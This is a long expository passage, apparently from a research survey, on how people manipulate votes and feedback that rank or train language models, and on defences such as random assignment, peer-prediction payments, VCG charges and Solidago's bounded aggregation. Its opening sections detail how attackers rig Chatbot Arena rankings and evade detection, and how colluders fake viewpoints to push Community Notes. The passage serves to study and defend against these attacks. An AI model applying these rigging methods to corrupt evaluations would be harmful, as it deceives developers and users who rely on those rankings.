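In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed that a simple classifier based on word counts could recognise a chosen model's answers more than 95% of the time, even with the models' names hidden to prevent people from voting for a favourite. They then simulated an attacker who voted only when she recognised her target.

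| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker has to submit many more prompts than votes because her target seldom appears, so a limit on prompts hinders her more than a limit on votes. If each account could submit 100 prompts, moving the target from fifth place to first would take 2,060 accounts. Huang and colleagues estimate that attacking a site with no defences would cost about $440, mostly for building the classifier. The real site already had bot protection and other safeguards.

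One test for malicious accounts calculates how likely an account's votes would be if they came from an ordinary user, and flags the account if fewer than 1% of simulated ordinary users have votes that unlikely. On a site with 100,000 honest users, this would flag about 1,000 of them. The test could identify attackers who voted at random whenever their target was absent, but attackers who followed the public ranking in those cases evaded it easily.

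To detect attackers, Huang and colleagues tried publishing slightly incorrect scores. An attacker who relies on the published ranking copies its errors, while honest users vote on the answers in front of them, so the false scores act as hidden gold questions. Adding more noise made attackers easier to detect but also made the public ranking less accurate.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack. A Bradley-Terry fit connects all the scores, so a vote between two other models can change the target's rank. For example, an attacker can vote against the model ranked just above her target even when her target wrote neither answer. The site has over 190 models, and only about 1% of comparisons involve any particular one, so an attacker who uses every comparison wastes far fewer than one who votes only when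 her target appears.

In simulations based on 1.7 million past votes, Min and colleagues raised models' ranks by adding hundreds of false votes. In one case, about 27,000 ordinary votes raised a model by one rank, while rigging raised it by 15. We expect this attack to be harder to detect by looking at votes on the model it helps, because most of the false votes are on comparisons between other models.

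Both studies used offline copies of the ranking, so they show what an attacker could do to the scoring method but not how often the live site would catch her. Chatbot Arena said in early 2025 that it knew of no real attempts to manipulate its ranking.

### Agreement across usual opponents

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, publishes a user's note on a post only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. A large group with one viewpoint can't get a note published by voting together. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the core of the algorithm, which predicts each rating, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), as

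rating = μ + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

where μ is the general average. The algorithm infers all of these values from past ratings. A note needs a score above 0.40.

For a single note, this amounts to plotting raters' ratings against their viewpoints and fitting a line. Suppose raters at −0.5 all give a note 1 and raters at 0.5 all give it 0. The line slopes down and has a height of 0.5 at viewpoint 0, and the slope accounts for the one-sided support. If both sides give the note 1, the line is flat and its height is 1. The note's score comes from the line's height at viewpoint 0, after an adjustment for raters' leniency.

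A rater's viewpoint is only a summary of her past ratings, so colluders can pose as opponents by rating other notes differently, then all support the same target. In a simulation, 100 false accounts that each rated 100 notes reached viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4. A simple correlation test also misses such a group, because its members have deliberately disagreed on almost everything else.

The next table shows the share of recent notes that fewer than ten added ratings could push over the threshold.

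| Note's original score | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all unpublished notes) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

Selvam and colleagues emphasise the 10.7% figure, but 7.0% matches the viewpoints their simulated accounts reached. They estimate that ten accounts and ten votes cost $30.50.

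They also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. Suppose all existing raters sit near −0.5 and give the note 1. If a new rater at −1 gives it 0, a line through both points reaches 2 at the centre. The real algorithm penalises extreme values, which limits the effect but doesn't always prevent it.

The live system also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. The last rule does little against accounts that have already faked opposing viewpoints. Looking for accounts that rate together is more relevant, but it relies on repeated behaviour, so it is unlikely to detect a group that acts together only once. Selvam and colleagues tested the core algorithm on past data and didn't measure how many attacks these defences would stop. Four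 of the seven authors work on Community Notes.

Requiring agreement from both sides also makes it easier to block a note than to publish one. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the open-source algorithm on simulated ratings from 10,750 people, some of whom marked down every note they thought helpful enough to publish. When these raters reached about 12% of the total, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes.

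The collapse came from a filter that removes raters who often disagree with the final verdicts. While bad raters were few, the filter usually caught them. Once they could push enough helpful notes below the threshold, the verdicts matched their ratings and the filter stopped working. An eighth of the raters, acting without coordination, produced the same failure as a false majority. Truong and colleagues also report that 5% to 20% of raters could suppress specific helpful notes they targeted. These exact proportions of raters may not apply to the live system, since the simulated algorithm suppressed over 40% of helpful notes even when every rater was honest.

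X's newest defence makes it harder for colluders to choose which notes to target. The system asks some contributors to rate particular notes, calculates a score from only those ratings, and withholds a note if this score differs too much from its usual one. If the system asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts to get the same number of ratings into the sample.

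A developer who pays annotators can get the same protection by assigning comparisons at random. If 5% of annotators collude and five people label each comparison, colluders form a majority on only about 0.1% of comparisons. Random assignment stops helping when most annotators are lying, and the developer then needs a trusted sample. If 60% collude, for example, they form a majority on 68% of comparisons.

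## Payments and weights that reward truthful feedback

A designer can limit the effect of false labels and look for the people who give them. She can also discourage lying by setting up the system so that a person who lies loses money, future influence or the results of her own work.

### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's, so the designer doesn't need to know any right answers. The obvious version pays an annotator a fixed sum each time her report matches a colleague's, but this can penalize honesty. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's answers are safe and annotators judge safety correctly 80% of the time. An annotator who thinks an answer is unsafe is more likely to be wrong than right, so she should expect a colleague to agree only 38% of the time and would earn more on average by calling the answer safe.

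Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a remedy in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013). They pay a rater for agreeing with a colleague on a shared task, minus their rate of agreement on unrelated tasks. In this example, the colleague has a 38% chance of calling the shared answer unsafe and calls 26% of other answers unsafe. The label "unsafe" therefore earns 0.38 − 0.26 = 0.12 on average, and "safe" earns 0.62 − 0.74 = −0.12.

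The next table applies the payment to two people who compare pairs of answers. Each person recognises the better answer 80% of the time, and the better answer comes first in half of the pairs.

| What they do | Agreement on the same pair | Agreement on different pairs | Payment to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| One inverts her answers | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
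| Both always pick the first answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both guess | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both invert their answers | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both pick the longer answer | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A lone liar earns 0.36 less per label than she would by telling the truth. But honesty is her best choice only if most of her colleagues are honest, which is a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness. If a share q of her colleagues invert their answers, she earns 0.18 × (1 − 2q) per label by telling the truth. This falls to zero when half of them lie, and beyond that point lying pays more.

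If all annotators invert their reports, they earn as much as if they had all told the truth. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) cites a proof that no payment scheme can make truthful reports earn more in this case unless the designer knows something in advance about what honest reports look like. We would not worry much about this, because the annotators would all have to agree to invert everything, and a few gold questions would expose them.

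The last row is a more serious problem. The longer answer is easy to identify, and two people who both pick it always agree, so each earns nearly three times as much as an honest annotator. They don't have to conspire, since several lazy people might each think of using length as a shortcut. The usual theorems exclude this case by assuming that an annotator learns nothing from a pair except her own noisy judgment of which answer is better.

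### Comparisons and rankings

Dasgupta and Ghosh's method requires tasks that are alike and independent beforehand. Comparisons are linked, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C probably prefers A to C. Chen, Feng and Yu designed a payment that uses these links:

1. An annotator compares answers A and B.
2. The designer picks a third answer, C. One colleague compares C with B, and another compares C with A.
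3. If the annotator preferred A, she gets a bonus if the first colleague preferred C to B, and a penalty if the second preferred C to A.
4. If she preferred B, she gets the bonus if the first colleague preferred B to C, and the penalty if the second preferred A to C.

If she actually prefers A to B, then B is probably the weaker answer, and C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. For example, suppose the three answers have a true order that nobody knows beforehand. People pick the better of two neighbours in that order 80% of the time, and pick the best over the worst 90% of the time. If she prefers A, the first colleague prefers C to B with probability 0.6, and the second prefers C to A with probability 0.4. With a bonus and a penalty of 1 each, she earns 0.2 on average by telling the truth and −0.2 by lying.

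The proof relies on strong stochastic transitivity, which means that whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A beats C even more often than A beats B or B beats C. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies this condition. The designer also has to collect the comparisons that link each pair to a third answer, which can multiply the total number of comparisons by up to six, but each annotator needs to label only one pair. Chen, Feng and Yu also prove that no other payment based on three such reports makes honesty best in every case of this kind, except for versions that rescale the payment or add a sum the annotator can't influence.

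They tested the payment on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. Over 75% of the people would have earned a positive amount from their real answers, compared with about 50% if all the answers had been random. Real tastes can therefore be similar enough for the payment to favour honest answers over random ones. The test couldn't establish whether the payment makes people more honest, because nobody in the dataset was responding to it and the false reports were random instead of strategic. The researchers had also chosen people with similar backgrounds to avoid large violations of transitivity, though they report that the payment remained robust in less uniform groups.

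Annotators also have to be able to afford a bad result. In the original formula, the payment is −2, 0 or 2. The paper suggests adding 1 to keep anyone from owing money, but the payment could still be −1, so the designer has to add 2.

The same three researchers and Grant Schoenebeck later extended the idea to whole rankings in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). An annotator gains one point for each pair of answers that she and a colleague put in the same order, and loses one for each pair they put in opposite orders. If she ranks three answers A, C, B and her colleague ranks them A, B, C, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so she scores 1 out of a possible 3.

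This payment subtracts nothing for agreement on unrelated tasks. It relies on the assumption that all answers are equally likely to be the best before anyone reads them. An annotator who prefers A to B then has no reason to expect her colleagues to prefer B. Annotators may differ in reliability, as long as each is more likely to see a pair in its true order than in the reverse.

If her colleagues are honest, an annotator is at least as likely to reach any given score by being honest as by lying, and more likely to reach some scores. This is a stronger guarantee than a higher average. Someone who needs 50 points to get more work may not care about her average and might prefer a risky lie if it made 50 more likely, but under this guarantee no lie does.

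Honest annotators who agree on 68% of pairs would average about 1.1 points when ranking three answers. If they all instead rank the answers in the order they appear, each scores 3. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the answers separately for each annotator. They prove that if annotators can't coordinate on labels or positions, no strategy earns more than ranking truthfully, and the only other strategy that earns as much is for everyone to completely reverse their true rankings.

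Shuffling doesn't stop people from ranking by length, though. Rephrasing the answers enough to hide their lengths might, but it would also change what people are judging. We would therefore pay for agreement only if we also included gold questions in which the shorter answer is better, and similar checks for other obvious shortcuts.

### Minority tastes and outside motives

Peer prediction treats disagreement as noise around a shared truth, and on questions of taste it can pay sincere people to lie. In the earlier example, 70% of annotators like blunt answers and 30% like tactful ones. If each type of answer comes first half the time, an annotator who honestly picks the tactful answer agrees with a random colleague 30% of the time on the same pair and 50% of the time on different pairs, so she earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. If she pretends to like blunt answers, she earns 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

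Chen, Feng and Yu acknowledge this problem and give the example of people ranking the features of a phone. An early adopter whose pay depends on the answers of two late adopters may do better to hide what she wants. They also propose a version for social networks, which pays users for agreeing with a friend and penalises them for agreeing with a stranger. They tested it on the listening records of 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm. The average payment was 0.37 for real reports of whether each user listened to Lady Gaga, and close to zero for random answers. This version might protect a minority whose members know each other. A social network could use it, but a company that hires annotators rarely knows who their friends are.

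Agreement payments also do little to deter someone with a reason to lie about one subject. The annotator in the earlier example lies on 20 of her 1,000 pairs to promote a company. If one unit of payment is worth $0.50, the lies cost her 20 × 0.36 × $0.50, or $3.60. If the company offered her $100 to lie, the developer would have to raise the unit to about $13.90 to deter her. Each honest annotator would then earn about $2,500 for the 1,000 labels, instead of $90. If the developer knew which 20 pairs were at risk, raising the unit for those pairs alone would cost about $50 per annotator. The developer can therefore afford to deter outside payments only if it can guess which pairs they will target.

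### Charging people for their effect on others

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism charges each person for the loss that her report causes everyone else. The designer picks the policy with the highest total reported reward, and each person pays

charge = the best total the others could have had without her − the total the others get from the chosen policy

In the earlier example about brevity and warmth, action a is worth 0.5 to each of two people, while action b is worth 0.75 to person 1 and nothing to person 2.

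| Person 1's report | Action chosen | Her reward | Her charge | What she keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | a | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Exaggerated | b | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Lying gets her the action she prefers, but she has to pay an amount equal to person 2's loss. The same argument works for any number of people. Each person ends up with the group's total reward, minus an amount that depends only on other people's reports. She therefore wants the policy that maximises that total, with her own rewards counted at their true value, and reporting honestly gets her that policy.

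This makes the mechanism strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever other people report. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply because the mechanism uses money, and everyone prefers to pay less. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues describe such payments as a standard way around the theorem but exclude them from their own setting. In 2024, Sun and colleagues, Park and colleagues, and Soumalias and colleagues each applied such payments to language models that serve several parties.

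In RLHF, both totals in the charge have to include the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the designer has only estimates of people's rewards. Suppose the designer can use an honest person's labels to estimate her reward for each policy to within ε. By our calculation, she can gain at most 2ε by lying, however many other people there are and however badly the designer has estimated their rewards. Errors about other people don't create an incentive to lie, because the designer uses the same estimates to set the charge and choose the policy. This compares well with the median-based method, whose guarantee also depends on the coverage term. If training falls short of the best policy, the possible gain grows by the size of the shortfall.

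Computing the charges takes an extra training run for every principal, because the designer has to train a policy without each person's feedback to find the total the others could have had without her. The designer can approximate this total without giving her a reason to lie. She can't influence it, so an error only makes her pay too much or too little.

The principals, including honest ones, make the payments. In the example, person 2 owes 0.25 for her honest report because without it the outcome would have been b, which is worth 0.25 more to person 1. Few annotators would accept a job in which they might owe money for stating their preferences. The designer can pay each person a fixed amount to cover what they might owe, but she then has to fund those payments. Charging principals suits organisations that already pay for influence. Duetting and colleagues (2024), whose work Liu, Wang and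 colleagues mention, designed auctions that combine the outputs of several language models for advertising.

VCG also requires people's rewards to be measured in money, which is harder to satisfy. Bradley-Terry rewards aren't, because they measure only how consistently someone prefers one answer to another. Asking people what they would pay gives amounts in money, but those amounts depend partly on wealth. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues raise the same objection to costly voting. Suppose a change would help a rich person a little and harm a poor person a lot. She would pay $250 for it, but he could afford only $100 to stop it. VCG would make the change and charge her $100, even though the change harms him more than it helps her.

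Two colluders can avoid all charges. Suppose person 1 and an accomplice both claim that b is worth 10 to them and a is worth 0. The accomplice's report alone would get b chosen, so person 1's report doesn't change the outcome and she pays nothing. The accomplice pays nothing for the same reason. A person with two accounts can do this alone, so VCG is unsafe wherever fake accounts are easy to make.

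Under these payments, an outside motive counts like any other preference. If a competitor would gain $1 million from a model that gives bad advice, and the advice would cost the other principals $200,000, the competitor can report honestly, get the bad model chosen, and pay $200,000. That charge doesn't include harm to anyone who isn't a principal. The designer therefore has to decide beforehand which policies to rule out, no matter how much someone would pay for them.

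### Weights that follow accuracy

A designer can take influence away from people whose reports turn out to be wrong, instead of charging them money. Hao and Duan (2024) studied annotators who report the probability that one answer is preferred to another, and who distort it to pull the result towards their own interests. According to Liu, Wang and colleagues' summary of the model, the platform doesn't know at first which annotator is most accurate and tries to find out over repeated rounds.

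The update rule has to be chosen with care, or it will reward exaggeration. We illustrate the principle with a simple rule in which an annotator's error is the squared difference between her reported probability and what happened (1 if people preferred the answer, 0 if not):

new weight = old weight × (1 − η × (her error − the average error))

The average counts each person's error in proportion to her weight, so the weights always add up to 1. η, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weights change.

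Suppose an annotator believes that people will prefer answer A with probability 0.7. Her expected squared error is 0.21 if she reports 0.7 and 0.30 if she reports 1. Reporting her true belief minimizes her expected error, so an annotator who cares only about her future weight should be honest.

She may also care about the current result. With a weight of 0.1, reporting 1 instead of 0.7 moves the combined estimate by 0.03. With η at 0.5, the same lie lowers her expected weight by about 0.004, so she loses at most 0.004 of influence in each later round. If she has fewer than about seven rounds left, she gains more influence by lying than she loses. In her last round, nothing deters her. An annotator who can open a new account after losing weight is deterred just as weakly, unless new accounts start with very little influence.

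The designer needs to observe an outcome to check reports against, and many preferences have none. She could check the reports against the choice of a randomly selected user, but then she is asking annotators to predict what users would choose, not what they themselves prefer. Suppose 70% of users prefer A, while one annotator would pick A only 10% of the time. If the annotator reports 0.1 as her own preference, her expected error is 0.57, compared with 0.21 for someone who reports 0.7. With η at 0.5, she loses about 18% of her weight per round and has about 14% of her original weight after ten rounds. She can keep her weight by predicting other people's choices instead of reporting her own preference.

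Accuracy weights require no payments, but they reduce the influence of sincere dissenters as well as liars. We would therefore use them to learn from skilled forecasters what the public wants, not to decide whose values count. A lying majority defeats these weights too if the platform treats the group's own verdict as the outcome to be forecast.

### Bonuses for effort

Most annotators don't want to distort a model, but many would like to finish sooner. Liu, Wang and colleagues analyse the problem of rushed work as a contract between a company and an annotator who decides what share of the comparisons to judge carefully. The company can't observe that share, so it bases her pay on how she does on a sample of checks, such as comparisons it shows her twice.

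A common contract pays a fixed bonus to anyone who passes a threshold. Suppose the company repeats 100 comparisons and pays the bonus if at least 85 answers match. As before, careful answers match 95% of the time and guesses match half the time.

| Share treated carefully | Expected matches | Chance of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 90.5 | 97% |
| 80% | 86 | 68% |
| 70% | 81.5 | 22% |

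Dropping from 100% to 90% lowers her chance of the bonus by about 3 percentage points, while dropping from 90% to 80% lowers it by another 29. She will probably settle near 90%. More checks don't solve this, because they let her aim closer to the threshold without missing it. The company can raise the threshold, but then some annotators who work as carefully as it wants will miss the bonus by bad luck.

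A linear contract pays the same amount for every match. Each drop of ten points in care costs her 4.5 expected matches wherever she starts, so she has no threshold to aim for. Liu, Wang and colleagues measure a contract by how much worse off it leaves the company than if the company could see the annotator's effort and pay for it directly. With n checks, and constants ignored, the loss is

threshold bonus: 1/√(I × n × log n)

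linear pay: 1/(I × n)

where I is the information in one check. Going from 100 checks to 1,000 cuts the loss tenfold under linear pay but only about fourfold under a threshold. They prove that no contract of any kind improves faster than the linear one.

If an annotator treats a share η of comparisons carefully, then I = c²/(1 − c²η²), where c measures how strongly care is linked to passing a check. The value of c is 0.9 for the repeated questions in the table, but only 0.16 for checks by an expert who shares the public's tastes when opinion on every comparison is split 70 to 30. If η is 0.9, the company therefore needs about 90 expert checks to match one repeated question, roughly the same ratio as for detection.

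These results apply to annotators who dislike uncertain pay, since the company has to compensate them for the risk of bad luck. To choose the best rates, the company would need to know how unpleasant the annotator finds careful work and how much she dislikes risk. It rarely knows either, so it would have to adjust the rates by trial and error.

Repeated questions have the same weakness as agreement payments. Someone who always picks the longer answer, or a strategic liar who tells the same lie twice, matches herself every time and earns more than a careful annotator. Basing the bonus on gold questions deals with annotators who always pick the longer answer, but not with a liar who answers the gold questions truthfully. Annotators can also collude by telling each other which questions are gold. Liu, Cai and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Checco, Bates and Demartini on an attack of this sort,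 and warn that a company with a small set of gold questions is vulnerable to it.

Liu, Cai and colleagues did pay real annotators a bonus, worth half the base payment, in the Prolific experiment described earlier. The experiment shows that such a contract is easy to run, but it couldn't test whether the contract makes people more careful because every participant had the same offer.

### Demonstrations with real consequences

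A demonstrator who lives with the results of her own work loses something by giving a false demonstration, even when no money changes hands. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues call mechanisms that use this loss "collegial", and they propose one that learns more about each person's preferences than their favourite option.

A single demonstration often reveals too little. Suppose one person values three actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle action has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it. Their mechanism gets a full ranking from each person by having the robot work with people in turn:

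1. In each round, every person chooses an action, and the robot carries it out only if that person hasn't chosen it before. She gets the reward for it.
2. An action earns 1 point if she chooses it in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on.
3. After each round, there is a small chance that the robot stops and picks a final action at random. With M actions and M rounds, these chances add up to one half.
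4. If it reaches the end, it picks the final action by a lottery in which each action's chance is proportional to its points.

People who prefer rewards sooner will choose their favourite action first, and the lottery gives them no reason to do otherwise. Each person hands out the same total number of points, so choosing a worse action earlier only moves some probability to it from a better one. In the example, the middle action gets 1 point out of 3.67 and wins about 30% of the time overall. The expected total is 0.66, and the best possible is 0.8.

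Fickinger, Critch and colleagues prove that the best possible total is at most a constant times √(M log M) times the mechanism's expected total, where M is the number of actions. With 100 actions, that factor is about 21 before the constant. The guarantee doesn't weaken as more people join, but it is too loose to justify using the mechanism when there are as many options as a chatbot has possible answers. Every person would also have to consider every action.

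The designer has to know how much the demonstrations matter to the people who give them. A principal who gives a false demonstration loses something by doing the work worse than she could have. This loss is a good defence against fake accounts, since each account has to do real work, but a much weaker one against groups that share their gains. Suppose the robot can give anyone at most M in reward, and a liar loses slightly more than M by giving a false demonstration. Nobody will lie for her own benefit. But if one lie would bring ten people M each, the other nine can easily compensate the liar. To prevent this, her loss would have to be ten times M. An outside sponsor could also compensate her.

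Fickinger, Critch and colleagues distinguish two ways in which pranksters exaggerated their influence on Tay, by sending extreme messages and by sending a very large number of them. The paper's mechanisms address only the extreme messages. Even among honest people, someone who works all day gives the system far more demonstrations than someone who works for an hour, so the designer also needs to limit how much each person's demonstrations count.

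### Are payments practical?

Developers who use paid annotators already have a budget, a record of who gave each label and a way to pay bonuses. Payments based on agreement between annotators don't require experts, and they can use the overlapping labels that many projects already collect. They would add a penalty for false labels where there is none now, and even a small penalty may deter people who were only trying to save time.

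The pay is also noisy. Under the payment in the first table, an honest annotator who labels ten pairs earns 1.8 on average and a guesser earns 0, but the guesser earns at least as much as the honest annotator about a third of the time. After 100 pairs, this happens about 4% of the time. People who label only a few pairs may reasonably feel that the system pays at random, and they may stop trying. Chen and colleagues report that, in simulations and on the sushi data, their payment followed the quality of people's reports more closely than the alternatives they tested. This matters as much for whether annotators trust the system as for whether honesty is the best strategy in theory.

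Truth-telling theorems also assume that people work out what is best for them. An annotator who doesn't understand a payment rule can't respond to its incentives, and one who partly understands it may conclude that she should guess what others will say. We think paying linearly for answers to gold and repeated questions has the best chance of working, because a developer can explain it in a sentence.

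These methods help little with unpaid users who vote on a public chatbot's answers. Paying for each vote would give people a new reason to create fake accounts, and charging for votes would drive sincere people away. Only accuracy weights require neither money nor burdensome work, but they are the least suited of these methods to questions of value.

We know of no experiment that randomly assigned preference annotators to flat pay or to pay that rewards truthful answers and compared their labels. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. One group would get flat pay, another a linear bonus and a third an agreement payment. The researchers would secretly offer some people in each group a reward for favouring one brand, to measure how large the reward must be before people misreport under each payment. If each annotator labels 50 pairs, and accuracy varies between people with a standard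 deviation of 10 points, about 80 people per group would be enough to detect a 5-point difference in accuracy between two groups. Testing several sizes of secret reward would take more people. The researchers should also include questions on which people sincerely disagree, and check whether the payments push the minority towards the majority's answers.

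## Measuring the robustness of a pipeline built from several stages

Most of the guarantees so far cover a single stage, but a liar can exploit any stage. *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (Hoang, 2020) argues that we should judge these systems as a whole, from data collection to output, because the weakest component often limits the robustness of the rest. To do this, a developer has to know how much damage a liar can do at each stage and whether later stages reduce or increase it.

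Solidago is a good worked example because Hoang and colleagues publish its formulas and settings. It runs on Tournesol, a public website where people compare pairs of YouTube videos and report which one they would recommend more widely. By September 2024, over 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos. The average video had therefore appeared in only about 11 comparisons, so a few fake accounts could outnumber the honest people who had compared it.

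| Stage | What it does | Limit on influence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Gives each account a trust score from 0 to 1 | One person's vouches change total trust by at most 4 times her own trust |
| Voting rights | Decides how much each account counts on each video | Extra votes for untrusted accounts total at most 2 + 0.1 × the trusted total |
| Preference models | Turns each person's comparisons into scores | She directly affects only the videos she compared |
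| Scaling | Puts everyone's scores on a common scale | No overall limit proven for Tournesol's version |
| Aggregation | Combines people's scores for each video | The result moves by at most 0.1 per unit of voting right |
| Display | Converts the result to a scale from −100 to 100 | A change of 0.01 never becomes more than 1 displayed point |

### Trust and voting rights

Tournesol gives a trust score of 1 to people with a verified email address from an organisation that controls who gets one. A World Health Organization address would qualify, but a Proton Mail address would not, because anyone can open several. Everyone else starts at 0 and gains trust when trusted users vouch for them.

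A person who vouches for n others gives each of them

0.8 × her own trust / (n + 5)

The 5 stands for an imaginary recipient who absorbs part of a person's vouching power, so someone who has vouched for only a few people can vouch for another and take little away from the others. Someone with a trust of 1 gives 0.13 if she vouches for one person, or 0.08 each if she vouches for five. No account's trust can exceed 1.

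The first limit follows from the factor of 0.8, which Hoang and colleagues call β. A fully trusted person can pass on at most 0.8 in total. The people who receive it can pass on at most 0.8² = 0.64, and so on. The sum is

β + β² + β³ + … = β/(1 − β) = 4

An attacker can get close to this limit. If she has a trust of 1 and vouches for 1,000 fake accounts that all vouch for each other, the accounts get a total trust of 3.9, compared with 1.1 for ten fake accounts. The limit applies to each trusted account, so someone with three verified addresses can create three times as much trust.

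If only trusted people could vote, newcomers would have no say. Solidago therefore adds up the trust of everyone who compared a video and allows extra votes of up to 2 + 0.1 times that total. It uses them to raise the least trusted accounts to a common minimum voting right, which can't exceed 1. (A private comparison counts half, because outsiders can't audit it.)

Suppose 50 fully trusted people and 100 people with no trust have compared a video. The untrusted people share an allowance of 7 votes, so each gets 0.07. If an attacker adds 9,900 fake accounts, each untrusted account gets 0.0007 and their total stays at 7.

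### Scores on a common scale

Solidago fits a separate preference model for each person, using a version of Bradley-Terry in which people compare two videos and rate the strength of their preference from −10 to 10. A small penalty on large scores keeps them finite. By our calculation, someone who makes a single comparison gets a gap of about 1.7 between the two videos' scores if she rates her preference at 5, and a gap of 10 if she rates it at 10. Exaggeration therefore has a large effect at this stage, and the aggregation stage has to limit that effect. Solidago also estimates how uncertain each score is and gives uncertain scores less influence on the result.

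The scaling stage deals with people who have seen different videos. Someone who compares only excellent videos will give some of them low scores, while someone who compares only bad ones will give some of them high scores.

A simple remedy is to rescale each person's scores separately, for example to a range of 0 to 1. Allouah and colleagues prove that no reasonable method of this kind works when people score only a few items each. In their counterexample, everyone agrees that item 1 is worth 1, item 2 is worth 2, and so on. Each voter scores items 1 and 2 and one other. After rescaling, items 3 and 1,000 both score 1, because each is the highest-scored item for the voters who scored it.

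Allouah and colleagues' alternative, an algorithm called Mehestan, compares people who have scored the same items. If one person puts A above B by 2 points and another puts A above B by 4, this counts as one vote for doubling the first person's scale. The algorithm combines many such votes with a robust average, then uses a similar method to find how far to shift each person's scores up or down. This solves the scaling problem but lets people affect each other's scores. They warn that a malicious voter may try to shrink an opponent's scale until the opponent appears almost indifferent.

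### Why one vote can't move the result far

To combine people's scores for one item, Allouah and colleagues use a regularized median. If person i has voting right wᵢ and gives the item a score of xᵢ, the result is the value of z that minimises

z²/(2L) + the sum of wᵢ × |z − xᵢ|

We can picture each person pulling the result towards her score with a force of wᵢ, however far away the score is. A spring pulls the result back towards zero with a force of z/L. The result settles where the forces balance.

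Now suppose someone with voting right w joins and wants a higher score:

1. She adds an upward force of at most w.
2. If the result rises by d, the spring's downward force grows by d/L.
3. The other voters can't help the result rise further. As it passes someone's score, that person stops pulling it up and starts pulling it down.
4. The result stops rising once the extra resistance equals the newcomer's force. The extra resistance is at least d/L, so d can't exceed L × w.

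The same argument applies to someone who wants a lower score or who leaves. In the earlier example, four people reported 0, 0, 1,000 and 1,000, and a fifth person could move the ordinary median by 1,000. With L = 0.1, the regularized median of the four reports is 0, and a fifth report of 1,000 raises it to 0.1.

The drawback is that items with few votes get scores close to zero. If five people all report 1,000, the result is only 0.5. A score of 3 requires at least 30 full votes, even if everyone agrees on it.

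Tournesol uses a regularized quantile instead of the median. With many voters, the result is close to the 20th percentile of their scores, so a video has to satisfy most people to do well. This requires voters who want a lower score to pull with full force and those who want a higher one to pull with a quarter of it. (The paper's formula swaps the two forces, which looks like a misprint because it would favour videos that only a fifth of voters love.) Nobody pulls with more than her voting right, so the limit of 0.1 per vote still holds.

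This choice of quantile lets a minority of about a fifth keep a video ranked low. Hoang and colleagues varied the quantile on 484 videos that many people had compared. The videos that dropped most in rank were political or concerned polarising subjects such as eating meat.

### Multiplying the limits

With a trusted total of 50, untrusted accounts get at most 7 extra votes, and each vote moves the score by at most 0.1. Together they can therefore move it by at most 0.7. Solidago displays a score of x as

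100 × x / √(1 + x²)

so a change of 0.7 from zero shows up as 57 points. The same change starting from a score of 2 shows up as only 4 points, because the scale flattens towards its ends. The largest displayed change is 66 points, when the score crosses from −0.35 to 0.35.

The figure of 0.7 is measured against the result that trusted people alone would have produced. Fake accounts can do more harm than this by crowding out honest untrusted people. In the example with 9,900 fake accounts, the 100 honest untrusted people go from 7 votes in total to 0.07, and the fake accounts get the other 6.93. Counting both the votes lost and the votes gained, almost 14 votes have changed, so the score can move by almost 1.4.

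One fully trusted person's vouches add at most 4 units of trust. Each unit also raises the allowance for untrusted accounts by 0.1, so voting rights on any video grow by at most 4.4.

| Change | Votes changed, at most | Shift in score, at most | Displayed shift from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trusted person vouches for accounts that have already voted | 4.4 | 0.44 | 40 points |
| Untrusted accounts join 50 trusted people | 7 | 0.7 | 57 points |
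| Fake accounts also crowd out honest newcomers | 14 | 1.4 | 81 points |

These limits are loose for most videos. The score moves by the full 0.7 only if no honest person's score lies in the range it crosses, for instance because half of the trusted people are at −5 and half at 5. If their scores instead spread evenly from −1 to 3, the regularized median is 0.71, and seven votes for a higher score raise it only to 0.91, or from 58 to 67 on the displayed scale. Tournesol's quantile rule also cuts the weight of upward votes to a quarter. Seven of them can then raise a score from zero by at most 0.175, or 17 points, while seven downward votes can still lower it by 57 points.

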